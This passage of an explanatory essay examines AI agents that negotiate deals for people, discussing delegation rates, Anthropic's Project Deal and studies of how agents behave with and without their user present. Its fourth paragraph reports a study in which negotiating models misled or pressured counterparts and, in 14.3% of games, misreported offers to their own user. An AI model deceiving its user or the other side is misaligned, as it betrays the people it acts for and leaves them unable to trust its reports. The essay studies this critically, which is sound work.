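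The experiments only partly support this, since people do delegate but many prefer to keep control. Suppose each side of a deal delegates with probability *d*, independently of the other. Two delegates meet in *d*² of all deals, and a delegate meets a person in 2*d*(1 − *d*). Dvorak and colleagues observed a delegation rate of 41% when delegation was secret. At that rate, 17% of deals would be between two delegates and 48% between a delegate and a person. Deals between two delegates outnumber deals between a delegate and a person only when *d* is above two thirds.

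This calculation assumes that everyone makes the same number of deals. A model can conduct far more negotiations than a person has time for, so deals between delegates could become the majority even if most people rarely delegate. People may still prefer to negotiate the deals that matter most to them themselves, such as a salary or a house purchase.

The argument also assumes that owners step back once they have given their instructions. Anthropic designed *Project Deal* that way, but says it doesn't think agents should work like this outside an experiment. Owners who stay involved can change the outcome. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations between models. In half of them, one side had a user who could give guidance at the start, answer questions along the way and refuse the final deal. In the other half, the model received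 only a description of what its user wanted.

A side earned 13.7% more on average when its user was present. The gains were largest in a simple sale and in the ultimatum game, where a better deal for one side is a worse deal for the other. There was no clear gain in two games where players divide several kinds of items and can both benefit by giving up what they value less. The average gain fell to 7% when the user took part only at the start, and it disappeared when the user sent only neutral messages.

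The models also behaved worse when a user was present. They misled or pressured the other side about twice as often, and in 14.3% of games they did something similar to their own user, such as reporting an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. This misconduct didn't earn the models better deals, and some of it persisted even when the user sent only neutral messages. But a language model simulated the users, and another model identified the misconduct, so it is still unclear how often real users would encounter such behaviour or notice it.

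Model-only experiments can vary the instructions too. In *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), a buyer's model shopping for headphones received either an exact secret budget or a description of a consumer that gave no dollar amount. Another model then read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay. This is a sensible test of a real danger, because a seller who can work out a buyer's limit can charge close to it. But researchers wrote the descriptions, and real customers might tell their models much more about themselves or leave out something important.

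Liang and Xu defend model-only experiments by arguing that delegates should be judged on whether they advance their owners' interests, whether or not they bargain like people. This is a good test for a firm that can state its interests as costs and profits, but it is harder to apply to people who have told a model only part of what they want. In *Project Deal*, one employee's model bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The models had agreed on a price, so in a market without people the purchase would have counted as a success.
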